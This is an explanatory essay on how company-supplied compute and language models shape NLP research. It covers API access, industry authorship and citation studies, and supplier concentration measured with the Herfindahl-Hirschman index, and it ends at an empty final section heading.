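# Company control of the computing power and models behind language-technology research, and what it means for independent research

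## What language-technology research runs on

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Its researchers build programs that translate, answer questions, summarise documents or flag abusive messages, and they study how and why those programs work. They publish mostly at conferences. The papers from the main conferences are collected in the ACL Anthology, a free online archive.

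Most language-technology research now involves a language model, a program that has learned to predict text from a very large amount of it. The model stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Setting these numbers, known as training, takes many specialised processors called GPUs, and companies have built nearly all of the models in wide use. University researchers therefore do much of their work with models that others trained, and often use machines that belong to someone else. People disagree about whether this narrows what researchers can study or produces results that nobody can check.

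### A project from start to finish

Work on a language model has three stages, and their costs differ greatly. The first, pre-training, adjusts the model's weights on a huge body of text until the model predicts that text well. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset, usually to fit the model to one purpose. Inference means running the finished model to get its output. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, ranks pre-training as the most expensive kind of research on generative models and querying an existing model as generally the cheapest. Researchers measure the processing power they use, or compute, in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) or in arithmetic operations.

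Models also differ in how much of them an outsider can get. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through an interface. For programmers this is an API, which lets their software send text to the company's machines and receive the model's output. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, though its maker may keep the training data and code secret. The maker of a fully open model releases the weights, training data and code.

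*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), a project on training models for tasks that have no single checkable answer, shows how these pieces fit together. The researchers started with two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B (the numbers give the parameters in billions), and did no pre-training of their own. Fine-tuning with their method took a little over 19 hours on four NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPUs, or about 77 GPU-hours. To evaluate the result, they ran inference on the same hardware over three public test sets, five times for each method. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, a closed model, then graded the answers through an API for about $15 per method.

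The researchers on that project can keep their copy of Qwen3 for as long as they like. But their scores depend on a grader that runs on OpenAI's machines, although they also used graders from DeepSeek and Google in an appendix.

Researchers also use closed models at the start of projects, to write training data. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to write about 840,000 short topic descriptions for about $300. The researchers used them in training adapters, which are small add-on components, for open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The experiments took about 200 GPU-hours in total.

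Some projects need little computing power. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a comparison of two ways to fine-tune a model that spots unsafe prompts, took 109 GPU-hours on rented consumer graphics cards and cost $88.60, after early trials on a laptop. Pre-training takes much more. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch on text generated by other models. The project used 16,044 H100 GPU-hours, more than half of them on exploratory work. It also needed a closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to produce the first examples. Generating the final training text took an estimated 4.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Meta used 164 times as many to train Llama 3 8B, one of the smaller models that researchers commonly download.

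### From one server to an API

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, recalled that ten years earlier researchers could train and develop most NLP models on an ordinary laptop or server. They also examined the logs of their own prize-winning 2018 system for analysing the grammar of sentences. Training it once took about 120 hours and would have cost at most $175 on a rented cloud machine. Developing it took 4,789 training jobs, the equivalent of about 60 GPUs running continuously for six months, and would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000. An estimate of research costs based only on a paper's final experiment may therefore miss most of the spending.

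The next change spared researchers much of the training. In October 2018, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented a model pre-trained at Google on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in all. The model learned to fill in hidden words from the words on either side. This training took four days on 16 TPUs, Google's own processors. Outsiders could then download the model, add one layer for a particular task and fine-tune the whole. Devlin and colleagues wrote that anyone starting from the same pre-trained model could replicate all the paper's results in a few hours on one GPU.

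When Google released BERT, Devlin and Chang (2018) predicted in *Open Sourcing BERT* that most NLP researchers who used the model "will never need to pre-train their own models from scratch", though Google also supplied the code for pre-training. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) report in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* that by 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the ACL Anthology cited BERT. A citation does not prove that a paper used the model. They also interviewed 26 NLP researchers about the field's history. Interviewees worried about so much work relying on one method, but they also credited shared models and software with letting people into the field. Some had seen the time a new student needed to get started fall from six months to a few weeks.

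OpenAI at first released its models in much the same way. In 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 out of concern about misuse, then published the weights when it saw little sign of any. A year later, it did not publish the weights of GPT-3. That model, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), had 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the larger BERT. OpenAI trained it on a cluster of GPUs that Microsoft provided. Instead of fine-tuning the model, users could often just write an instruction, perhaps with a few dozen worked examples before the question, although fine-tuned models still did better on many tasks. OpenAI discovered that a software bug had left some test material in the training text, but decided that repeating the pre-training would cost too much.

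OpenAI (2020) offered GPT-3 through an API rather than as a download, at first to a limited group of testers. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run so large a model, and the company could respond to misuse by changing who had access. An academic programme started with a very small number of researchers and drew tens of thousands of applicants. In November 2021, the company dropped the waiting list for developers in the countries it served (OpenAI, 2021). Users could send text and study the output, but they could not inspect the model to see how it produced an answer, or keep a copy of it.

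After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people no longer had to program to use one of its models. OpenAI (2022) had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a successor of GPT-3 on Microsoft's cloud and offered it on a web page, free during what the company called a research preview. A few months later, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced that software could use the same model for $0.002 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), a tenth of the price of the company's existing GPT-3.5 models.

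According to that announcement, a program that requested "gpt-3.5-turbo" would get whichever stable version OpenAI currently recommended. A program that requested "gpt-3.5-turbo-0301" would get a snapshot, meaning a fixed version, dated 1 March, which the company promised to support until at least 1 June. The difference matters for research because two researchers who both report using "gpt-3.5-turbo" may have tested different models.

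Downloadable models remained available in the meantime, including large ones from Meta, Alibaba, Google and others. OpenAI (2024) itself listed academic research on the internal workings of models as one benefit of open weights. Researchers now routinely use both closed and open-weight models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) finds that nearly half of the Anthology's papers since 2023 use a closed model from a major provider and slightly more than half use an open-weight one.

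### How researchers obtain machines and models

The most familiar source of computing power is a machine that the university owns. Gil and Jha describe laboratories with a workstation or a small cluster, paid for from one professor's grants. They also describe campus clusters with a few hundred data-centre GPUs, where researchers submit jobs and often wait a long time. Graduate students often maintain the laboratory's machines.

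Researchers can also rent computing power by the hour from a cloud company, or pay a model's owner by the token to use the model. Renting suits small and irregular jobs, but it can cost more than buying for heavy use. Strubell and colleagues estimated that buying the hardware for their 2018 system would have cost $145,000 plus electricity, about half the price of on-demand rental. The purchased machines could also have been used for later projects.

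Governments fund large shared computers and allocate time on them to researchers who apply. In the United States, a programme called ACCESS allocates much of this time. Applicants usually have to say in advance what they will run and what they expect to find. Gil and Jha consider this a poor fit for exploratory work done to conference deadlines.

Companies also give resources away. A gift may be money, hardware or time on the company's machines. Credits provide free cloud computing or API use, but only on the issuing company's service. Schemes such as Google's TPU Research Cloud, which provides free use of Google's processors, fall between gifts and credits. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), a Stanford paper, acknowledges the TPU Research Cloud alongside federal grants and a gift from Amazon. The weights of models such as BERT and Qwen3 are free to download, and no company needs to approve the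 project, but the researcher has to find a machine to run them on.

The last route is to work with or for a company. Academics and their students can use clusters of hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs through joint projects, internships and part-time appointments, though they cannot always publish what they find. Companies can also support outside projects. NVIDIA provided the compute for *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a set of Hebrew language models, and its engineers met the team regularly and advised on the training.

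A single paper often combines several of these. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how language models represent numbers, acknowledges a campus computing centre, the NLP group's own cluster, an ACCESS allocation on a national supercomputer, research awards from Amazon and Google, and GPUs from NVIDIA's academic grant programme. It calls the NVIDIA GPUs "essential" for one part of the work, training and analysing models with 300 million parameters. Labelling such a paper "independent" or "company-backed" would leave out most of the support it acknowledges.

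### The argument in five premises

These concerns are older than ChatGPT. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues warned that researchers with good ideas but no large-scale compute would have to turn to other problems. Dong and colleagues extend the concern from compute to models. They argue that when a field's findings rest on a few models under outside control, the owners' decisions about lifespan, price and access determine what science researchers can do and verify. The full argument has five premises.

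1. Much NLP research relies on resources that researchers do not own.
2. A few companies supply those resources.
3. Those companies can change, reprice or withdraw what they supply.
4. So published results may become impossible to rerun.
5. So the choice of research questions bends toward what the suppliers allow or favour.

Each of these premises can be true while the next is false, though people tend to assert them together. For example, researchers don't own the national supercomputers or campus clusters they use. A field that ran entirely on such machines would satisfy the first premise without depending on a handful of companies.

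Even when there are few suppliers, they don't necessarily keep control of what they supply. Google alone built BERT, and a large part of the field worked with it for a time, but Google cannot delete the copies on a university's computers. Suppliers keep much more control over models they offer as services than over models they release as files. The owner of a closed model can deprecate it, or announce its retirement, and later shut it down, after which nobody can use it.

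Some experiments can still be repeated after a company shuts down the closed model they used. If the model only wrote training examples, and the researchers published those examples, others can repeat every later step. They cannot repeat an experiment that studied the closed model itself. A price rise is a lesser problem because it makes a rerun expensive, not impossible. Rerunning the original experiment tests its reproducibility. Another team may also check the finding by replication, which means reaching it through a new experiment on another model, even long after the first model is gone.

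The fifth premise is the hardest to establish, and it does not follow from the fourth. Somebody's reasons for choosing an experiment cannot be inferred from the fact that nobody can repeat it. Research questions could also shift toward suppliers' interests even if every result were repeatable, for example through joint projects. Gil and Jha report that most academics can work at large scale only with companies, typically on problems that interest those companies. They also report that studies that need only API access, such as those on new ways of wording prompts, dominate the academic literature. Both statements rest on workshop participants' judgement, not a count of papers, and small university budgets could explain the second as easily as suppliers' wishes could.

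## What it means for research to rely on a company

The first premise of the argument is that much NLP research relies on resources researchers do not own. People usually defend it with indirect measures of reliance: how many papers run a company's model, how many have a company employee as an author, or how often researchers cite company work.

### Use, reliance and presence

A paper uses a company's model if the researchers ran that model at some point in the work. Reliance is a stronger claim than use. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) defines it as needing something so much that one could not survive or succeed without it, which leaves little room to choose an alternative. A paper has industry presence if an author works for a company or a company paid for some of the research.

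Research can use a company's model, have an industry presence, or rely on a company without doing all three. A university student who fine-tunes BERT uses Google's model, but the paper may have no industry presence. A linguist employed at Microsoft might study disagreements between human annotators without running any model. A team that labels its data with a closed model because someone already had an account does not rely on that model if a free one would have produced equally good labels.

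Use is the easiest of these to count. Dong and colleagues found closed models in nearly half of recent Anthology papers, but they did not examine what each paper used the model for. They therefore counted a project that would have failed without the model the same as one that used it only to add a row to a table.

Whether research relies on a company's model depends on what would have happened without it. The answer depends partly on what counts as a replacement. A team that can switch from an OpenAI model to one from Alibaba does not rely on OpenAI, but it may still have only company-made models to choose from. The answer also depends on what counts as success, because an experiment can be sound without a particular model and still fail to satisfy reviewers.

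### Four papers that use GPT-4

A count of papers that use closed models would treat different kinds of use alike. Suppose four teams use GPT-4, the closed model that OpenAI released in March 2023. One studies how GPT-4 behaves, another has it label data, a third has it grade the outputs of other systems, and a fourth adds GPT-4's score to a results table because reviewers expect to see it.

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) provide a way to separate such cases. They ask what a researcher wants to conclude and whether a closed or open-weight model gives enough information to support that conclusion.

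The team that studies GPT-4 relies fully on OpenAI as long as its conclusion is about GPT-4, because no other model can be substituted. Hundreds of millions of people use commercial chatbots, and Michaelov and colleagues accept that research on how such systems affect people should generally test the ones people use. A single demonstration that a product produces harmful output can matter too, even if nobody knows how often it happens.

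Many researchers who test a closed model, however, want to learn about language models in general, and a closed model is often the worse choice for that. The product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters or a search tool, and an outsider cannot tell which part produced an answer. Its owner also rarely lets researchers see the probability the model assigns to a continuation they choose. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater instead. To test whether a model's predictions fit the physical world, a researcher would compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water" as the filling. Anyone who can run an open-weight model can make this comparison.

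A team that uses GPT-4 to label data can often switch to another model, and it can check the replacement by comparing both models' labels with labels from people. For their audit, Dong and colleagues used Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, to extract the names of models from 74,029 papers, which is also a labelling task. They checked its results by hand on 100 papers and found an average accuracy of 94.6%. They then repeated the extraction with a Qwen model from Alibaba, and the results agreed 96.7% of the time on average. The project needed neither a closed model nor a particular supplier, although both models came from large companies. The two models might differ more on a task that requires more judgement than finding names.

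Replacing a judge is harder because the judge is part of the measurement. Michaelov and colleagues describe automatic text scoring, including the use of language models as judges, as brittle, noisy and subject to systematic problems, so two judges may rank the same systems differently. A team that compares only its own systems can pick any judge that agrees well with human raters, or report results from several, as the *LLM-as-a-Tutor* project did. But if earlier researchers published scores from GPT-4, a team that wants comparable numbers must either use GPT-4 too or obtain the earlier systems' outputs and grade them again. If it uses GPT-4, it does so because other researchers chose it, even if another model would be an equally good judge.

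The last team uses GPT-4 as a baseline, a system against which it compares its own. The scientific claim often does not require this comparison. If the team claims that a new training method improves an open-weight model, the most informative comparison is with the same model trained without that method. GPT-4's score can still show a level of performance that some system has reached, and Michaelov and colleagues allow closed models as an upper baseline, though an unstable one.

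The team may need GPT-4 to get a paper accepted at a conference, and official guidance is meant to remove that need. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) encourages authors who need language models for their research to choose open ones. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main NLP conferences, advises reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines, according to Michaelov and colleagues. Since October 2024 it has also let authors report common faults in reviews to the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers. Dong and colleagues would go further and require reviewers who request a larger or paid model to show that the paper's claim cannot be evaluated without it.

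The team relies on GPT-4 only if reviewers ignore this advice, and even then it needs the model to get published, not to answer its research question. The guidance does not show how often reviewers still ask for closed baselines.

### Company authors, grants and internships

*The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study measuring industry presence in NLP. It searched 78,187 publications for authors at the 100 largest technology companies on a stock-exchange list. The share of papers with at least one such author rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022, an increase of nine percentage points, which the paper reports as 180% growth. The list left out private companies, including OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts many downloadable models.

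They also studied careers by choosing one author at random from each long and short paper at ACL 2022, the field's flagship conference that year, and searching for the person's CV or website. Of the 701 people chosen, 681 remained after some withdrew and they could not reach others. Among faculty members with enough information online, 66% had received company funding, such as a grant or a research award. The figure was 72% in the United States and 69% in China, but 38% in Europe. Among students, 74% had held a company scholarship or internship. Europe was closer to the others on this measure, at 65%, compared with 81% in the United States and 75% in China.

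These figures describe people's careers, not the papers they presented. A professor who won a Google award ten years earlier counts as company-funded, even if Google contributed nothing to the 2022 paper. The percentages also leave out people whose websites give too little information, and Abdalla and colleagues could not tell whether those people had more or fewer company ties than the rest.

In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 Anthology papers, much the same literature that Abdalla and colleagues had studied. They counted any employer that they could reasonably take to be a for-profit company, and found that 27.65% of the papers had an industry author. The share peaked at 36% in 2022, a year for which Abdalla and colleagues found 14% using a shorter list of companies. It was still above one third in 2024, but the steep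 growth of the years before the peak had not continued.

Of the 16,226 papers with an industry author, all but 1,574 also had an author from outside industry. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that such joint papers have become more common at leading AI conferences since 2017 and 2018. A university team may work with a company because it needs the company's GPUs, or because a former student took a job there and kept working with an old supervisor, and readers can't tell which from the author list.

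### Tracing citations to their makers

Aitken and colleagues tried to measure reliance more directly by examining what papers build on. They randomly sampled 100 of the 829 papers from EMNLP 2022, one of the field's leading conferences. In each paper, they recorded the citations that mattered most to the work: the pre-trained models, the datasets and the best earlier results on the same tests. If a paper tackled a restricted version of a task, for instance by training only a small part of a model, they also recorded the score that others had reached without the restriction.

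They then looked up who had made each cited work. When a model had been built by further training BERT, they counted both BERT and the newer model. They classed a work as industrial if at least one of its authors worked for a company, which meant any for-profit employer.

Of the 100 papers, 87 used at least one pre-trained model, and companies had produced nearly all of these models. The share using one was 86% both among papers by academics alone and among papers with a company author. Building on an existing model was therefore normal practice for company researchers as well as for university laboratories that could not afford pre-training.

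Aitken and colleagues' main conclusion is that researchers cite industry work at more than three times the expected rate. They grouped the cited works by year of publication and smoothed the yearly figures, because some years had few citations. They then compared the industry share in each year with the industry share of the whole Anthology, using data from Abdalla and colleagues. They reasoned that the two shares should be about equal if researchers chose what to build on without regard to who made it. But among cited works from 2022, industry accounted for the majority of every type they recorded, while only 13.3% of that year's Anthology papers had an industry author.

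Not all of these citations mean that a paper used the company's work. A team that beats an earlier score from Google has to cite Google's paper, but may never have run Google's model. The citations of models and datasets are better evidence that a paper builds on something a company made.

### How the ratio depends on the baseline

The 13.3% is a weak expected rate for two reasons. It counts only large listed companies, whereas Aitken and colleagues counted every for-profit employer when they classified the cited works. It also covers the whole archive, including workshops, where industry authors are less common. Over the full period Bosten and Kleinberg studied, industry authors appeared on 18% of workshop papers and 35% of EMNLP papers. In the EMNLP 2022 sample, the share was 44%.

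The table shows how much the choice matters. Aitken and colleagues describe the industry share of citations from 2022 only as a majority, so the calculation uses 50%, the lowest value that fits.

| Papers used for comparison | Industry share | Ratio if 50% of citations are to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Anthology, 2022, large listed companies (Abdalla and colleagues) | 13.3% | 3.8 |
| EMNLP, 2019–2021, large listed companies (Abdalla and colleagues) | about 25% | 2.0 |
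| Anthology, 2022, any company (Bosten and Kleinberg) | 36% | 1.4 |
| EMNLP 2022 sample, at least one company author (Aitken and colleagues) | 44% | 1.1 |
| EMNLP 2022 sample, classed by the majority of authors (Aitken and colleagues) | 23% | 2.2 |

The 2.2 may be too high because the majority rule was applied to the sampled papers but not to the works they cite. When Aitken and colleagues applied the rule to both, they found the same pattern, but weaker. The 44% comes from a sample of 100 papers, so the true share for the conference could easily be nine or ten percentage points higher or lower.

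The 36% figure is probably the fairest of these baselines because it covers papers from the right year that researchers could have cited, and it counts any company. It is still imperfect, since NLP researchers also cite work from outside the Anthology. With this baseline, the excess falls from almost fourfold to at least 1.4 times, and it could not exceed 2.8 times even if every cited work came from a company.

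Company authors appear on 44 of the 100 papers. This 44% is a poor estimate of the expected rate of citations to company work, because it describes the papers doing the citing rather than the papers available to cite. But Aitken and colleagues found that authors tend to cite work from their own type of institution, so some of the extra citations probably come from company researchers citing other companies' work. This explains little of the reliance on industry's pre-trained models, because academics also overwhelmingly used them.

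Another study applied a single definition of industry to both sides of the comparison. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, including ACL and EMNLP, and identified company funding from the acknowledgements. For each type of funding, they divided the citations that papers received by the number expected from their share of all papers. Company-funded papers did not rise above the expected level until 2021, and papers without funding had a higher ratio than company-funded ones until 2022. This is a much weaker preference for industry than Aitken and colleagues reported, as they found industry above the expected rate in every year. However, Gnewuch and Ruas counted different things, including every citation, however minor, and looking at funding instead of employers.

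Even with a perfect baseline, the ratio would not measure reliance. If companies wrote 90% of a field's papers and received 90% of its citations, the ratio would be 1, yet researchers might have no alternative to relying on them. A high ratio could mean only that company models were convenient. The 13 papers without a pre-trained model are more informative, because they show that EMNLP accepted some work that didn't use one. Aitken and colleagues infer from the small number of these papers that doing without such models is largely infeasible. That is plausible for many topics, but the count does not show how many of the other 87 teams had a workable alternative.

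Aitken and colleagues state that their work is "not proof of industry capture", meaning that it does not show private interests changing what the field studies or concludes.

Their sample also consists of papers written before ChatGPT came out. Since then, Bosten and Kleinberg have extended the count of industry authors to 2024, and Dong and colleagues have measured model use up to June 2026, but neither team traced models, datasets and earlier results to their makers, as the original study did. The threefold figure is therefore not a measure of citation habits in 2025 or 2026.

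### Software, benchmarks and reviewers

Interviews can help explain why researchers choose their tools. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, as ChatGPT and then GPT-4 came out. Several said the field had moved from code written within each research group to a few shared software packages. Gururaja and colleagues call this a "software lottery", because a method is more likely to succeed if the common software makes it easy to try. One interviewee said that nobody could build a competitive system alone: "You have to start [with] the infrastructure that is there."

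Companies provide some of that infrastructure. Meta, for example, created PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. But shared software can also make researchers less reliant on any one model. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of the transformers package, which lets researchers run, analyse and train many kinds of language model with the same code. A team using it may be able to switch from a Meta model to an Alibaba one with little extra programming.

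Benchmarks, which are shared tests on which researchers compare systems by score, create a different kind of pressure. Gururaja and colleagues report that their interviewees saw higher benchmark scores as the only results that reviewers accept without further justification. Consistent with this view, Aitken and colleagues counted 73 claims to a new best result in the sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022. If a paper needs a high score to get published, and the highest scores require a company's model, then its authors rely on that model in the sense that they need it to succeed.

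The opinion piece *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* (Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis, 2024) makes the strongest form of this argument. It calls the use of large companies' technology a "nonchoice" as long as the field remains focused on results, because nobody else supplies that technology. Part of the reliance therefore comes from how researchers judge one another's work. Conferences could reduce that part by giving more weight to papers that explain something without setting a record. This would not help the team that studies GPT-4, because its question is about the product itself.

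Companies were not the only source of pressure for higher scores. Interviewees dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, after the 1993 release of the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked by hand. Some largely credited or blamed DARPA, the US military's research agency, which began to require measurable progress as a condition of its grants. Some interviewees regretted the loss of money for risky ideas, while others said that common tests had brought researchers together and helped them abandon elegant methods that did not work well.

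These accounts show how reliance can arise, but not how common it is. Gururaja and colleagues chose interviewees for their variety and found some through other interviewees' recommendations, so they are not a representative sample of the field. The interviews ended about two months after GPT-4 was released, too early to capture how researchers would come to use it.

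## How few companies supply the models

Supplier concentration is the degree to which a few companies provide what a field uses. A field can rely heavily on company-made models and still have low concentration if those models come from many companies. Concentration also differs from access inequality, which is the degree to which a few researchers or institutions hold most of what is available. If one company gave the same model to every university for free, concentration would be as high as possible, but access would be equal. Access would be very unequal, despite low concentration, if twenty companies sold similar models at prices only five universities could pay.

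An audit by Dong and colleagues provides most of the evidence on who supplies NLP's models. It also measures how unevenly institutions and countries use those models. Dong and colleagues call both "concentration", but the second finding concerns access.

### What 74,029 papers used

The audit covered all papers published since 2018 that were in the ACL Anthology on 24 June 2026. Of these 74,225 papers, 174 had no downloadable PDF and another 22 yielded no usable text, which left 74,029. More than half of those, 42,019, appeared in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT.

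Dong and colleagues gave Gemma 4 the text of each paper without its bibliography and instructed it to list every model the researchers had run, whether as their own system, as a starting point for fine-tuning or as a baseline. A keyword search would not have worked, because NLP papers name many models that their authors never ran. For each model it listed, Gemma had to copy a short passage showing the model in use. The instructions favoured including doubtful cases, so the counts may contain some models that nobody ran. Gemma listed 689,588 mentions, which the team sorted by rule into closed models, open-weight models and older models of BERT's generation. The rules classified models by access rather than ownership, so Alibaba's Qwen-Max counts as closed although most Qwen models count as open-weight.

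The hand check of 100 papers covered the 425 models that Gemma had listed, so it could catch models listed by mistake but not necessarily ones Gemma had missed. The second run, with a Qwen model, was a better test for omissions, although two models can miss the same name. The two runs agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An error rate of around 5% matters little for the main result, because the gap between OpenAI and everyone else is far larger.

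Since 2023, 47.8% of papers have used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Over the whole period, 20,575 papers used one, and OpenAI's models appear in 19,619 of them, or 95%. Google's closed models appear in 4,793 papers and Anthropic's in 3,383. Closed models from all other companies appear in a total of 1,716 papers, and Alibaba's, the most common of these, appear in only 566.

Open-weight models are slightly more common, with 53.6% of papers since 2023 using at least one. No developer dominates them as OpenAI dominates closed models. Across the whole corpus, Meta's open-weight models appear in 15,126 papers and Alibaba's in 8,788. The French company Mistral AI follows with 5,359, then Google with 4,372 and the Chinese company DeepSeek with 3,815.

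### Turning the counts into an index

Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, they square each supplier's percentage share of a market and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single supplier gives an index of 100², or 10,000. Two equal suppliers give 50² + 50², or 5,000, and ten equal suppliers give 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index therefore gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index.

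The audit does not include this index, but its paper counts are enough for a rough version. In the table, each supplier's share is its paper count divided by the total for its group.

| Supplier | Papers | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed models** | | | |
| OpenAI | 19,619 | 66.5% | 4,420 |
| Google | 4,793 | 16.2% | 264 |
| Anthropic | 3,383 | 11.5% | 131 |
| All others | 1,716 | 5.8% | 34 |
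| Total | 29,511 | 100% | 4,849 |
| **Open-weight models, five leading developers** | | | |
| Meta | 15,126 | 40.4% | 1,630 |
| Alibaba | 8,788 | 23.5% | 550 |
| Mistral AI | 5,359 | 14.3% | 205 |
| Google | 4,372 | 11.7% | 136 |
| DeepSeek | 3,815 | 10.2% | 104 |
| Total | 37,460 | 100% | 2,625 |

The figure for closed models is about 4,800, roughly what two equal suppliers would produce. Treating "all others" as one company makes it slightly too high, but leaving out their squared share would lower it only to 4,815. The figure for open-weight models is about 2,600, which corresponds to a little under four equal suppliers. The 2,600 is an upper limit because the calculation omits smaller developers, and including them would reduce the other companies' shares.

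These shares are based on counts of papers, so they are not true market shares. A paper that ran GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude is counted once for each of the three companies, so the total for closed models is much larger than the number of papers. OpenAI can therefore appear in 95% of the papers but have a share of only 66.5%. The counts also give the same weight to a team that sent OpenAI a million requests and a team that sent it fifty.

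The audit's figures also combine data from more than eight years, during which the leading suppliers changed. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that Meta's Llama was the most used model family in conference papers from 2022 to 2024. Much of Llama's lead in the audit comes from those years.

The index also depends on whether closed and open-weight models belong to one market. If they do, the eight rows for named companies become seven suppliers, because Google appears in both groups. Alibaba's count also rises by its 566 closed-model papers. OpenAI's share falls to 29%, Meta's is 23%, and the index drops to about 1,900, equivalent to roughly five suppliers of equal size. In this calculation, a paper that used both Gemini and Gemma counts twice for Google.

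Economists define a market by whether buyers could switch between products, and for researchers that depends on the task. Either kind of model often works for labelling, so the combined figure of 1,900 is suitable there. The open-weight figure is more suitable for studies of a model's internal workings. For a study of ChatGPT itself, the index is 10,000 because only one company supplies it.

### How concentration has changed since 2023

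A different count makes it possible to follow the index over time. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles from all the sciences and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model in the research. The search had to distinguish models from other things with the same name ("Solar" is a language model, but the word usually refers to solar energy) and use from mere mention. It also had to exclude statements that the authors had used ChatGPT to help write the paper. The classifier that identified use agreed with its training labels 89% of the time.

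About 40% of these papers used a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen. Because each of them counts toward only one family, the shares add up to 100% and the index has its usual meaning. In 2023, GPT models accounted for 80.9% of the single-family papers, which alone puts the index above 6,500. In the first half of 2026, their share was 44.2%, followed by Qwen with 22.0%, Llama with 8.6%, Google's Gemini with 6.2% and Anthropic's Claude with 4.0%. Combining families from the same company gives an index of about 2,700 for that period, equivalent to almost four suppliers of equal size, up from about one and a half in 2023.

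This is a large fall in three years, though much of it came from one new supplier. Qwen made up half of the open-weight choices in single-family papers in 2026. Dunivin describes dependence on suppliers as "distributed rather than dissolved".

Concentration can also be stronger within a research community than worldwide. Dunivin estimated the probability that a 2026 paper used a Chinese open-weight model, adjusting for publication date and research area. It was 37.1% for papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution and 9.2% for papers with no observed link to China. However, affiliation data covered only about 40% of the 2026 papers that relied only on Qwen.

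Papers that use a single model family are a minority, and Dunivin regards them as mostly applied work, in which researchers pick one model as a tool. Papers that use several families are more likely to study the models themselves. Among these multi-family papers, Qwen had almost caught up with GPT by 2026, appearing in 62.1% compared with GPT's 64.6%. The proportion using Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3%.

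### When findings describe one company's product

Concentration affects what researchers learn as well as what models cost. Dong and colleagues argue that because 95% of closed-model papers use OpenAI's models, much of what researchers know about language models is knowledge about one provider's product. If a team tested only GPT-4o and found that its answers on moral questions resembled American opinion more than Korean opinion, the team might conclude that language models have an American bias. But the pattern could come from OpenAI's choice of training text, or from the people who rated the model's answers during fine-tuning.

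The same problem can arise with safety filters, which differ between companies, and with the way a model divides text into tokens. A language that needs more tokens per sentence costs more to process, but a study of these costs for one company's model may not apply to another's.

Repeating such studies may not expose the mistake. If a hundred teams all used GPT-4o, they could all make the same error, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. A peculiarity of one model would affect only one result if each team used a different model. Dong and colleagues compare this to algorithmic monoculture, in which many decisions depend on the same system and therefore go wrong in the same cases. They also point out that one decision by OpenAI about price or access would affect a large share of studies at once.

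The main objection is that the 95% includes every paper that used at least one OpenAI model, and many of those papers also tested competitors' models. According to the audit's counts, between 4,793 and 8,176 papers used a closed model from Google or Anthropic, depending on how many used both. So OpenAI was the only one of the three closed suppliers in 60% to 77% of the closed-model papers.

At the main NLP conferences in 2026, 65% of papers used a closed model and 88% used an open-weight one. These add up to 153%, so at least 53% of papers used both, which is about four in five of those that used a closed model. In 2023 the figures were 33% and 23%, so it is possible that no paper used both.

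Dunivin's data suggest the same for science as a whole. The proportion of papers that used only GPT models fell from about 45% in 2023 to 16% in the first half of 2026. These figures are the share of papers that used a single model family multiplied by GPT's share of those papers. Many of the GPT-only papers used GPT as a tool and drew no conclusion about language models, so the proportion with the problem that Dong and colleagues describe should be smaller.

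Testing many models does not always provide independent evidence. Papers that used open-weight models ran 4.6 different models on average, with a median of three, but the audit counted two sizes of the same Llama model separately. One supplier can also affect every result in a paper that tests models from several suppliers. If GPT-4 wrote the test questions and graded the answers, its peculiarities could influence the scores of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The audit's counts cannot show how often this happens.

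The argument therefore fits the 2023 literature much better than the 2026 literature. Even so, Michaelov and colleagues observe that researchers often choose between closed and more open models without examining or documenting the choice, which makes it harder for readers to judge how widely a result applies.

### Chips, clouds and data centres

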